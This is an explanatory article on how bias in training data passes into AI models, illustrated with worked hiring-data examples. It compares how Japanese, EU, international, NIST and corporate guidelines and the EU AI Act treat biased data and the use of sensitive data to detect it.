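# Bias and fairness requirements in AI development guidelines, and the problem of removing bias from training data

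## What is bias in training data, and how does a model learn it?

Bias in training data is a systematic difference in how a collection of examples represents or treats people or groups. It matters because most artificial intelligence (AI) systems now in use learn from examples. To build a system that recognises good job applicants or safe borrowers, developers give a computer many past cases and let it find rules that fit them, rather than writing the rules themselves. If prejudice affected those cases, the rules can reproduce its effects. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) gives the best-known statement of the problem, which is that an algorithm can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision makers.

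Governments and standards bodies have since published guidelines, standards and laws for dealing with such bias. Some early documents called for developers to exclude biased data, while later ones call for them to look for bias, reduce it and judge what remains. Both approaches require some idea of what unbiased data would be, which most of the documents don't provide.

### Learning from past decisions

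An employer that wants software to sort job applications starts with its records of earlier applicants. Each record holds features, which are facts about the applicant such as a degree or a home postcode, and a label, which is the recorded outcome the software should predict. Here the label is whether the employer hired the person. Together the records are the training data, which *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines as data used for training a system "through fitting its learnable parameters". Those parameters are adjustable numbers in a formula, called the model, that turns features into a prediction. Training changes the numbers, usually in many small steps, until the predictions are as close as possible to the labels.

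Suppose the employer has records of 1,000 past applicants, 600 men and 400 women. It hired 300 of the men and 100 of the women, so the hiring rates are 50% and 25%. Take the simplest possible model, one whose only feature is sex and which gives everyone in a group the same score *s* between 0 and 1. Write 1 for "hired" and 0 for "rejected", and measure error as the squared distance between score and label. If the employer hired a share *p* of a group, the average error for that group is

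*p*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *p*)*s*²

and this is smallest when *s* equals *p*. Training therefore settles on 0.5 for men and 0.25 for women. Giving women 0.5 as well would raise their average error from 0.1875 to 0.25, and the next training step would push the score back down. Nobody has told the model to prefer men. Matching the record is its whole task, and the record contains the preference.

A realistic model does the same thing with hundreds of features. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), submitted to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, describes an employer that has consistently turned down graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges. A model fitted to those decisions can learn to give such graduates lower scores. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and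 colleagues, 2026) recounts a similar case at Amazon. The company's résumé-screening system, trained on the records of a male-dominated recruitment process, learned to penalise terms and experiences more common among women, and Amazon dropped it.

### What the hiring figures leave open

The gap between 50% and 25% does not show how prejudiced the employer was, or whether the employer was prejudiced at all. Suppose someone could know which applicants were qualified, and suppose the employer hired only qualified people. The three histories below would all produce the same records.

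| History | Qualified men | Qualified women | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employer rejected half of the qualified women | 300 | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| The employer hired every qualified applicant | 300 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Fewer women were qualified, and the employer rejected a third of those who were | 300 | 150 | 300 | 100 |

Bias accounts for the whole gap in the top row, differences between the applicants account for all of it in the middle row, and both contribute in the bottom row. The training data contains only the last two columns.

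The pooled figures can also hide how the applications were spread across jobs. Suppose there were two jobs, and the employer hired 70% of applicants for one and 20% for the other, regardless of sex. If 360 men and 40 women applied for the easier job to get, and 240 men and 360 women for the harder one, the totals would again be 300 men and 100 women. Statisticians call this effect Simpson's paradox. More detailed records would reveal it, but they would not show who was qualified, because the employer never saw the rejected applicants at work. Even the middle row does not prove that the hiring was fair, because women may have had less access to the training that the job requires, or the employer may have defined "qualified" in a way that suits the men it already had.

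### Statistical bias and unfair bias

Much of the confusion in this field arises because "bias" has two meanings. Statisticians use it to mean systematic error, where a sample or measurement misses the truth in the same direction each time, without implying wrongdoing. In law and ethics, it means disadvantage without reasonable justification, and even a perfectly accurate record can contain a lot of it.

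A diagram by Mitchell, Potash and Barocas, which the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich uses in lecture slides (Stoyanovich, in *Responsible Data Science*), separates societal bias from statistical bias. It shows the world as it should and could be, the world as it is, and the world according to data. Past injustice creates the gap between the ideal world and the actual one, while unrepresentative samples and measurement errors create the gap between the actual world and the data. Better data collection can close only the gap between the actual world and the data. To bring a system closer to the ideal world, a developer must make the data or the model depart from the world as it is. Stoyanovich accepts that designers may sometimes introduce statistical bias on purpose to correct for societal bias.

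Not every systematic difference is a fault. The technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, distinguishes the bias a system needs to do its job from unwanted bias. For example, a model for hiring lorry drivers should favour people with a lorry licence.

US courts recognise two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute (a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law restricts discrimination). Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms one group disproportionately. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) quotes a rule of thumb from federal employment guidelines, which takes a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as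 evidence of adverse impact. In the hiring example, the ratio is 25 to 50, or one half, well below four-fifths. The employer may still defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and that the business needs it.

Schwartz and colleagues wrote their report, Special Publication 1270, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and later documents often borrow its division of AI bias into three categories:

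- **Systemic bias** comes from the procedures and practices of institutions that favour some groups over others. It needs no conscious prejudice, only a majority following existing rules. An employer that recruits through its current staff's acquaintances would be a case.
- **Statistical and computational bias** comes from samples that do not represent the population, and from errors in processing and modelling. Records from a single branch office, used to build a model for the whole firm, would have it.
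- **Human bias** is systematic error in people's thinking, such as an interviewer's attachment to a first impression. It affects those who build and use a system as well as those whose decisions fill the training data.

Schwartz and colleagues designed the scheme partly because they thought attempts to deal with AI bias had concentrated on datasets and algorithms and overlooked the institutions and people around them. They also state that no AI system can have zero risk of bias. If they are right, a guideline that demands zero risk cannot be met.

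### Underrepresentation, label bias and proxies

Most discussion of bias within training data concerns three problems. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) defines each in measurable terms.

A group is underrepresented when its share of the training data is smaller than its share of the people the system will be used on. Women make up 40% of the 1,000 past applicants, so if half of next year's applicants are women, the data underrepresents them. This causes harm when different things predict success in different groups. Barocas and Selbst imagine a job at which a few older employees excel, with credentials unlike those of their many younger colleagues. A model fitted to both groups together will learn to give more weight to the younger employees' credentials, because the data contains more examples of them.

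Label bias means the recorded outcomes are systematically wrong or slanted against one group. Arrest records are a standard example, because police have concentrated on poorer neighbourhoods and an arrest is only a stand-in for a crime. Ceccon and colleagues express the severity of label bias as the fraction *f* of a disadvantaged group's truly positive cases that are labelled negative. In the hiring table, *f* is one half in the top row, zero in the middle row and one third in the bottom row. Someone with only the employer's records cannot compute *f*.

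Ordinary testing does not reveal label bias either. Developers usually hold back some of the records and check the model's predictions against them, but those records have the same biased labels. Barocas (2019) points out in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that models trained on tainted examples therefore look good under standard evaluation. In the top row of the table, a model that copied all of the employer's decisions would score 100% on such a test while turning away 100 qualified women. One that picked exactly the 500 qualified applicants would score 90%, because it would disagree with the record in 100 of 1,000 cases.

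A proxy is a feature, or a set of features, from which a protected attribute can be predicted. Ceccon and colleagues measure the strength of proxies by how well a second model, trained on all the other features, predicts the protected attribute. Their experiments suggest that proxies combined with label bias do more damage than underrepresentation, which has received most of the attention.

### Why deleting the protected attribute does not work

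Removing the column that records sex, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, fails when other features act as proxies for sex. Suppose that 200 of the 400 women mention a women's professional association on their résumés, that no man does, and that the employer hired these women at the same 25% rate as the other women. A model whose only input is whether a résumé mentions the association will give a score of 0.25 to those who mention it. It will give about 0.44 to everyone else, a group of 600 men and 200 women of whom the employer hired 350. Half of the women still receive the full penalty, and more features that correlate with sex would let the model identify many of the others.

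Experiments on application documents support this, though the strength of the signal varies a good deal. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) used letters for a medical residency programme. Language models identified the applicant's gender with 63% accuracy even after the researchers changed every name and pronoun to a female form. Masking the most telling words lowered accuracy only to 60%, so a weak signal remained.

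Leininger and colleagues had language models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, pairing each profile with 40 different names so that qualifications were identical across the sexes. They then removed names and contact details and neutralised gendered nouns. A simple classifier that used only word frequencies could still reliably tell which résumés had originally had a woman's name, because the résumés differed slightly in the choice between neutral words of similar meaning. Since the profiles were the same, the language models must have introduced those differences. Traces of ethnicity were much weaker.

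In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added hobbies, languages, activities and volunteering to name-free synthetic résumés for jobs in Singapore, then asked language models to infer each candidate's gender. The models scored between 0.911 and 0.980 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. The researchers had chosen the additions to match stereotypes (building computers for men, baking for women), so gender would probably be harder to infer from real résumés. When 18 models judged the résumés, they tended to favour those with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men, although the job-relevant content was the same.

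The problem with deleting the proxies too is that many of them are useful. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose data omits skin colour and whose system predicts loan defaults from postcodes instead. Postcodes may correlate with both people's ethnicity and their finances. The recruitment-software firm Evolv faced a similar choice when it found that distance from home to work was among the best predictors of which employees would quit. Barocas and Selbst report that Evolv dropped the feature because of residential segregation, while other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how strong a correlation with a protected group must be before it becomes worrying.

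Even finding the proxies takes judgement. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, warns that an average correlation can miss a feature that gives away only some members of a group, as the women's association does. Sharma's test looks instead for the most revealing value of each feature, and measures how far that value shifts the odds of membership:

odds after seeing the value = *B* × odds before

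Here *B* is how many times more common the value is inside the group than outside it. In the hiring example, the odds that a random applicant is a woman are 400 to 600. If a postcode is three times as common among women as among men, the odds for an applicant from there rise to 2 to 1, so two in three are women. A rule based on a fixed percentage, such as "remove any value whose holders are 95% from one group", would treat groups unequally. It requires a *B* of 19 for a group that makes up half the population and about 614 for one that makes up 3%, so proxies for small minorities would nearly always pass. Sharma proposes a fixed threshold for *B* instead, but leaves each organisation to choose it. The test also examines one feature at a time, so it can miss a combination of features that each look harmless.

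### Guidelines, standards, procurement rules and laws

Documents on bias in AI differ in legal force. A voluntary guideline is advice and creates no legal duty. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry describe their *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026) as non-binding soft law, and NIST's report on bias is also voluntary. A technical standard, such as those of ISO and IEC, sets out agreed terms and methods. It is also voluntary until a contract or a law refers to it. The EU's AI Act, for example, provides for "harmonised standards" and "common specifications" that companies can use to comply. A procurement rule governs what a public body may buy. It reaches developers through the contracts they sign, so a company can avoid it by not selling to that buyer. Japan's government adopted procurement guidelines for its own use of generative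 AI in May 2025. A law binds everyone within its scope, and authorities or courts can enforce it. An American employer that uses a model to hire, and hires women at half the rate of men, may have to defend that model under the Civil Rights Act, whichever guideline the model's developers followed.

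## What do voluntary guidelines ask developers to do about biased data?

Japan's government has reworded its advice to developers on biased data several times since 2023. In October 2023, the news agency Kyodo obtained draft guidelines from a government panel on AI strategy. The draft called on AI developers to be careful not to use biased data for machine learning, according to Kyodo's story in The Japan Times. This is a journalist's paraphrase, and the draft's own wording may have been more guarded. Read literally, the instruction would bar the employer in the hiring example from using its records if they were biased, but the employer could not tell from the records alone whether they were.

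The finished *AI Guidelines for Business* came out in April 2024 and replaced three older documents. According to *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (Iino [飯野], 2024), a presentation from the economy ministry, these were the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' guidelines for AI research and development (July 2017) and for the use of AI (August 2019), and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's governance guidelines (January 2022). The two ministries kept the merged guidelines voluntary because, according to *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.1* (2025), legislation lags behind the technology and detailed rules might inhibit innovation.

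Japan has since passed a law to promote AI, which took full effect in September 2025, but the ministries still describe version 1.2 of the guidelines, dated 31 March 2026, as non-binding. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) reports that a handbook and a chatbot to help companies apply the guidelines are under consideration.

### Efforts to eliminate bias, and a decision about the rest

Under the fairness principle in version 1.2, every business that develops, provides or uses AI should try to eliminate unfair and harmful bias against people on grounds such as race, gender, national origin, age, political opinion and religion. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and its partner ministry concede that some bias is unavoidable even then. Before going ahead, each business should decide whether that bias is allowable "from the viewpoints of respect for human rights and diverse cultures".

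This decision is the biggest change from the 2023 draft. Whether data is biased is at least partly a factual question, but deciding which biases are allowable takes a value judgment, and the principle gives little help with that. It sets no numerical limit and requires no outside review, so the company that wants to sell a system also judges its remaining faults. The ministries do ask businesses to consult people from varied cultural and professional backgrounds about biases they may have missed. They also want the effort to match the risk and the company's resources, so a small firm with a low-risk product can do less and still follow the guidelines.

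Version 1.2 divides responsibility among developers, who build AI systems; providers, who put those systems into products and services; and business users. It does not cover companies that only supply data. Whoever develops, provides or uses the AI is responsible for the data, so a developer cannot shift responsibility for a biased data set to its seller.

One firm may hold all three roles. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.1* (2025) describes a "Company A" whose development department trains a model on past job applications and its recruiters' decisions about them. Recruiters in the company's foreign subsidiaries then consult the model when screening new applicants. As in the earlier hiring example, the model could learn the preferences of the recruiters who made the past decisions.

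### What the developer has to do

Part 3 of version 1.2 lists the duties specific to developers. Developers should take reasonable measures to control the quality of their data, train models on representative data sets, and check their systems for unfair bias, meaning a disadvantage to particular people or groups that has no rational explanation. The ministries repeat the last two duties for the design of the model, where they also want developers to consider every technical element through which bias could enter. These elements include user prompts, the reference information a model looks up and the outside services it calls on, which cleaning the training data would not address.

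Deleting protected attributes would not be enough either. In a footnote, the ministries warn that other data can act as proxies for race and gender, and add that bias can arise from a combination of attributes. For example, a system might treat older women badly even though its average results for women and for older people look acceptable.

The guidelines also ask developers to document how they collected and labelled data and which algorithms they used. If pursuing accuracy would compromise fairness, developers should consider business risks and social impact when deciding what to do, and keep records that would let them explain their part in the system later.

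The wording is stricter in places for providers and users. The ministries' *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) tells providers to "guarantee fairness of data" and business users to input only data with guaranteed fairness. No one could honestly guarantee the fairness of the hiring records without first saying what would make them fair.

### "Cannot be completely eliminated" and "no bias"

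The same outline appears to contradict itself. It summarizes the developer's duty on data in one sentence: because biases "cannot be completely eliminated", developers should use representative data sets and "check AI systems assume no bias". If some bias always remains, every system will fail a thorough check for no bias.

The phrase "assume no bias" comes from version 1.1. A copy of version 1.2 with the changes marked shows that the ministries replaced it in the main text with a check for "the absence of unfair bias". The old sentence also applied the description of unfairness, a disadvantage without rational explanation, to the biases that developers cannot eliminate instead of those they should check for. The revision corrected this, but the outline that the ministries issued with the same date kept the old phrase.

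Translation probably explains part of the problem. All these English texts are provisional translations, and the appendix to version 1.1 has "no unfair bias" in one passage and "no bias" in another. According to *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), a note on the revision, the ministries had also heard concerns that words with several meanings, such as "learning", might mislead readers.

Restoring the word "unfair" makes the two halves of the sentence compatible. Some bias will remain, and the developer checks for bias that nobody can justify. In the hiring example, the justification depends on whether fewer of the women were qualified. The records don't show this, so a developer who has only the data can't complete the check.

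### The methods in Japan's appendix

The appendix to version 1.1 suggests practical methods for each stage of development, and companies need not apply all of them. Before training, developers should decide which features to leave out. The ministries advise keeping race, ethnicity and gender out of the model except in limited cases, such as checking for unfair bias, and refer developers to Article 14 of Japan's constitution, which forbids discrimination by race, creed, sex, social status or family origin. The exception is important because an employer that deleted applicants' sex from its data could no longer check whether it hired men at a higher rate than women.

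Developers should also review the labels, because the people who assign them may be biased, intentionally or not. The ministries also list "attention to data representation" without explaining it, but in the same part of the appendix they note that data can under- or overrepresent some communities, and they want developers to check for this.

Another suggestion is to delete some records and adjust annotations until the gender ratio suits the purpose of the system. This leaves open which records to delete, and the choice matters in the hiring example. If the employer deletes 200 of the 600 men at random, the data will have 400 men and 400 women, but it will still show half of the men and a quarter of the women being hired, so a model would learn the same preference. If the employer instead deletes 200 of the 300 rejected women, both hiring rates become 50%. But this assumes that the model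 should not learn from those 200 rejections, and the employer doesn't know whether they were mistakes.

Weighting has a similar limit. The ministries mention inverse probability weighting, which gives more influence to records from groups that were less likely to be included in the data. If women are 40% of the records and will be half of next year's applicants, each woman's record gets a weight of 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, and each man's gets 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The two groups then count equally in training. This corrects the underrepresentation but doesn't change the labels, so a model that scores each sex separately will still give women a score of 0.25.

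During training, developers can add a penalty for unfairness to the error that the model tries to reduce. Call the men's score *m* and the women's score *w*. Leaving out a constant that training cannot change, the average error on the hiring records is the first two terms below, and the third is a penalty on the gap between the groups:

0.6(*m* − 0.5)² + 0.4(*w* − 0.25)² + *λ*(*m* − *w*)²

The number *λ* (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising the whole expression gives a gap of

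*m* − *w* = 0.25 / (1 + 25*λ*/6)

With *λ* at zero, the scores stay at 0.5 for men and 0.25 for women. At 0.24 the gap halves, with men at 0.45 and women at 0.325. As *λ* grows very large, both scores approach 0.4, the hiring rate for all applicants together. The appendix contains no recommended value, so somebody has to choose how far the model should depart from the employer's past decisions. Using this penalty also assumes that equal average scores are the goal, whereas the appendix offers several definitions of fairness and leaves businesses to specify one.

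Another option for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training favours the kinds they prefer. This can discourage offensive answers, though the raters have their own biases. After training, developers should monitor the results and periodically review the quality and quantity of the data.

The ministries also want a person involved in some decisions, including those that significantly affect particular people and those where the training data probably contains social bias against minorities. Hiring decisions would often meet both criteria.

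One case in the appendix, an automated lender called "Loan in 7 minutes", combines several of these ideas. It uses customers' transactions and information from credit agencies to decide what to offer them. Its developers consulted stakeholders from the design stage and assigned numerical weights to business criteria, such as income and employment, and to attributes relevant to fairness, such as age, gender and nationality. They also used algorithms to reduce bias against people with particular combinations of those attributes. According to the appendix, this makes it possible to balance fairness with business needs, but the description includes no approval or default rates, so readers can't tell how good the balance was.

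### International texts

The Japanese guidelines draw on foreign and international sources. The ministries' *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026) lists among its references the EU's ethics guidelines, a UNESCO recommendation, the G7's Hiroshima framework and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute.

The EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission appointed, are the closest to Japan's 2023 draft. The group asked developers to remove identifiable and discriminatory bias when they collect data, where possible. The qualifiers "identifiable" and "where possible" matter because developers cannot remove a bias they have no means of identifying, and sometimes cannot collect better data. The group also recommended a clear and transparent process for examining a system's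 purpose, constraints, requirements and decisions. Japan's fairness principle contains nearly the same list. The EU's guidelines were voluntary, and its binding duties came later with the AI Act.

UNESCO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, wrote in more general terms. In its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), UNESCO calls for all reasonable efforts to minimise discriminatory or biased applications and outcomes, so a developer would look first at how the system affects people. It asks governments to arrange for continual evaluation of the quality of training data. In its 2019 recommendation, the OECD asks developers and other AI actors to manage risks, including bias, throughout a system's life and to keep its data sets traceable. Its advice on representative data is also for governments, which it encourages to invest in open data sets.

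The G7 countries' Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) applies to organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. It encourages them to manage the quality of training data and data collection to mitigate harmful bias. Version 1.1 of Japan's guidelines repeated this point, but the ministries cut it from the common principles in version 1.2, leaving only a general line about "appropriate data input measures". Organisations can report publicly on how they follow the code, which at least gives outsiders something to question. By March 2026, 25 organisations had done so, nine of them Japanese companies.

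### NIST and company standards

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and the US government later announced plans to revise it. The framework divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities, "map" its understanding of a system's context and risks, "measure" its testing, and "manage" its response to the risks. Early on, developers record whether the data they selected is available, representative and suitable. They later evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. Before deployment, someone decides whether the project should go ahead, and the organisation documents the risks it has not removed.

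NIST's framework calls the goal "fair – with harmful bias managed" and warns that a system may still be unfair after developers have mitigated harmful bias. For instance, people with disabilities may be unable to use it. A developer who follows the framework documents the evidence and decides whether to proceed, but NIST doesn't set a level of bias at which the developer must stop.

Company policies vary widely in detail. IDEC, a Japanese maker of industrial control equipment, commits to designing and using AI "to avoid bias and unfair discrimination". The value is clear enough, but an engineer with 1,000 hiring records could not tell from this statement what to do next.

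The 2022 version of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* requires teams to identify the demographic groups that a system might serve badly, assess how well their data sets include those groups, collect more data to close the gaps and document the process. Teams also set targets for performance and for the differences between groups. If a system misses a target, they reconsider its design, including the training data. They must then identify and document any "justifiable factors" behind the differences that remain, such as background noise in speech recognition. Separate requirements for systems that allocate opportunities such as jobs have teams work to minimise differences in outcomes.

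### What a developer would do differently

The table sorts these demands by their main verb and shows how each applies to the employer's records. Version 1.2 of Japan's guidelines, NIST's framework and Microsoft's standard combine several verbs, so they appear in more than one row.

| Verb | Where it appears | What the developer of the hiring software would do |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude | Japan's 2023 draft (do not use biased data); EU ethics guidelines (remove discriminatory bias at collection where possible) | Decide before training which records are biased, then drop them or collect new ones. Under the draft, read literally, abandon the records if this proves impossible. Under the EU text, carry on with what is left. |
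| Examine | Version 1.2 of Japan's guidelines; NIST; Microsoft | Compare hiring rates and scores for men and women, check whether the data represents future applicants, and look for proxies. |
| Mitigate | Hiroshima code; UNESCO; OECD; Microsoft | Reweight or relabel records, add a fairness penalty, or collect more data, then test again. |
| Document | NIST; Microsoft; version 1.2 | Record where the data came from, who labelled it, what the tests found and which gaps remain. |
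| Justify | Version 1.2 (decide whether unavoidable bias is allowable); Microsoft (identify justifiable factors) | Explain why any remaining gap between men and women is acceptable, or don't release the system. |

A requirement to exclude biased data applies before there is a system to test. It is the strictest-sounding requirement and the hardest to carry out, because the developer must identify biased records without knowing which applicants were qualified. A cautious developer would abandon the project, while a careless one would delete the column for sex and declare the data free of bias.

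Examination and documentation are much easier, and a developer can do both thoroughly without making the system any fairer. The employer could accurately report that its model scores women at half the level of men and then release the model unchanged. Mitigation requires some change, but the word "mitigate" doesn't specify how much. In the penalty example, a *λ* of 0.01 would reduce the gap from 0.25 to 0.24, and the developer could truthfully call this mitigation.

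Justification is the only one of the five demands that requires someone to defend the bias that remains. This makes it the most useful of the five, provided that the person who hears the defence can reject it. At Microsoft, a reviewer inside the company can do so, because the standard binds the company's own teams. Under Japan's guidelines, the business both gives the explanation and accepts it. If the explanation is poor, the consequence the ministries describe is commercial. A business whose efforts society considers inadequate may lose opportunities and find it harder to maintain its value.

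## What does the EU AI Act require of training data?

The EU AI Act will legally require developers of "high-risk" systems to ensure the quality of their training data. Authorities will be able to reject a developer's explanation and fine a company that neglects this duty up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized firms, whichever is lower). The EU postponed the requirement in July 2026, and hiring software will have to comply from 2 December 2027.

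A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, education, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as toys and medical devices. If one of these products needs an outside assessment, AI that serves as its safety component is also high-risk.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, who develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. An employer that builds hiring software for its own use is both provider and deployer under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the latest changes marked.

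### Article 10, step by step

Article 10 sets out the Act's data requirements, which Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), reprints in a guide for companies. They apply to training data, the validation data developers use to tune a model, and the testing data used for the final check. If a system involves no training, only the testing data has to comply.

A provider must account for the origin of its data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. It needs suitable procedures for labelling, cleaning and updating the data. It must also state its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent".

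Whether the hiring records contain errors depends on those assumptions. If the label "hired" means only that the employer hired the person, all 1,000 labels are correct. If the provider treats it as a sign that the person was qualified, the number of wrong labels could be 0, 50 or 100, depending on which of the three histories is true.

The provider then assesses whether it has enough suitable data and examines that data for possible biases. Article 10 covers only biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The provider must take particular care when a system's outputs influence its future inputs. If the employer lets the model decide whom to hire and later retrains it on the results, the low hiring rate for women in the old records will reappear in the new ones and look like fresh evidence.

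The provider must take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases it finds, but it doesn't have to eliminate them. It must also identify any gaps in the data that would prevent it from complying with the Act, and work out how to address them.

Article 10 also requires providers to use data sets that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors in view of the system's intended purpose. The data sets must have statistical properties appropriate to the people on whom the system is meant to be used, and must take account of the place and setting. A provider with records from Berlin, for example, would have to consider whether those records suit a system for applicants in Lisbon.

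In the hiring example, women make up 40% of the records and perhaps half of next year's applicants. The employer could add records from elsewhere, because data sets can meet the standard in combination even if none does alone. But Article 10 doesn't specify how close to half is enough, and it contains no fairness measure for judging the finished model.

### Why the Act does not demand error-free data

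The European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, was stricter because it required data sets to be "free of errors and complete", with no qualification. Few developers could have followed this, or the Japanese draft's instruction not to use biased data. One mistyped postcode among the 1,000 applicants would have broken the rule. Completeness would have been just as hard to achieve, because the employer will never learn how the people it rejected would have performed.

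The proposal was also hard to reconcile with privacy. Some methods of protecting people in a data set blur details or add random errors, so a provider could have broken one law by trying to comply with another.

The Council of the EU, in which national governments sit, added "to the best extent possible" in December 2022. It said its changes would make the data rules more technically feasible and less burdensome. The final Act of 2024 kept the phrase, put "sufficiently" before "representative" and tied the whole standard to the system's intended purpose. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) states that the requirement for accurate and complete data should not affect the use of privacy-preserving techniques.

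A developer can obey the softer version, but an authority will find it harder to enforce. An inspector now has to show that the provider could reasonably have done better, whereas under the 2021 text it would have been enough to find an error.

### Bias that a developer may not measure

The duty to look for bias can conflict with another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so the employer can compare men with women under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

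It can't do the same for ethnicity. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority. The employer, which hired 400 people in all, may have hired 40 of the 100, the same rate as for everyone else, or only 10. Without a column for ethnicity, nobody can tell which.

An employer that guesses applicants' ethnicity from their surnames is still bound by the GDPR's limits on sensitive data, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveals sensitive information receives the same protection. The employer could ask applicants for explicit consent, which is one of the GDPR's exceptions. But people who need a job may feel unable to refuse, and those who agree may differ from those who don't.

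The 2024 Act contained its own exception, in Article 10(5), for providers of high-risk systems. Days before the exception was due to take effect, the European Parliament and Council of the EU replaced it with a new Article 4a, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (the Digital Omnibus on AI) of 8 July 2026.

Under Article 4a, a provider of a high-risk system may "exceptionally" process special categories of data, as far as this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It must meet six conditions, on top of the GDPR's own requirements:

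1. Other data, including synthetic (artificially generated) or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. The provider limits re-use of the data by technical means, and protects it with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures. These include pseudonymisation, such as replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the provider controls and documents their access.
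4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. The provider's records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Anonymised and synthetic data will often be inadequate for detecting bias. To test a hiring model for ethnic bias, the employer needs each applicant's ethnicity alongside the features the model uses, and a detailed résumé is hard to make anonymous. Synthetic applicants are useful only if they reproduce the real links between ethnicity and features such as postcode, so whoever creates them needs real data on both.

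The ban on sharing could cause trouble when an employer uses software built by another company. The employer may know its applicants' ethnicity, while the software company knows how to test and repair the model. A literal reading of Article 4a would stop the employer from giving the software company the data, and would stop either company from sending it to an outside auditor. The deletion rule is a problem because bias can return when the applicants change or the provider retrains the model, after the provider has deleted the data it used to find the bias the first time.

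### Permission without a duty

Article 4a is much broader than the exception it replaced. Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, may now use sensitive data to look for bias. All six conditions apply to them too. The processing must be strictly necessary to deal with the kinds of bias that Article 10 covers, such as those likely to lead to unlawful discrimination.

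This wider permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. For example, an organisation that sorts complaints with AI may test the system for ethnic bias under Article 4a, but the article does not require this. Laws against discrimination still apply to what the organisation does.

Deployers of high-risk systems have a smaller duty under the Act than providers. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. AESIA goes further and tells these deployers to follow the same measures as providers.

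General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, come under separate rules, which already apply and do not include Article 10. Providers must keep technical documentation that describes the training data, including, where applicable, their methods for detecting identifiable biases. They must also publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement, unless the model poses "systemic risk", but must still publish the summary. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, which the Act defines to include large-scale harm to fundamental rights. None of these rules requires the training data to be representative.

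A company that turns a general-purpose model into hiring software becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must have a written agreement with the model's supplier on the information, technical access and help it needs to comply with the Act. Article 10 leaves unclear how far the company is responsible for the billions of words someone else used to train the model.

### The dispute over sensitive data

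The European Parliament and Council justify Article 4a as a measure against discrimination. In a recital, they call detecting and correcting bias a substantial public interest, because bias harms people however the law classifies the system. Their example is a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences, which could shut some groups out of public services. They also note that deployers can cause bias. A hiring model that passed its provider's tests might still treat a minority badly in a region where the applicants are different, and the local employer is best placed to notice.

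In its proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the European Commission gave a more practical reason, which was to make it easier for companies to comply with data protection law. The draft also lowered the test from "strict necessity" to "necessary", according to the law firm Reed Smith in *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to parts of the proposal. In January 2026 they accepted its aim but wanted to limit the use of sensitive data to cases where the possible harm from bias was sufficiently serious (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Reed Smith reports that they also asked for the strict necessity requirement to be restored, for examples of lower-risk systems that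 would justify the exception, and for a clear statement that data protection authorities would supervise it.

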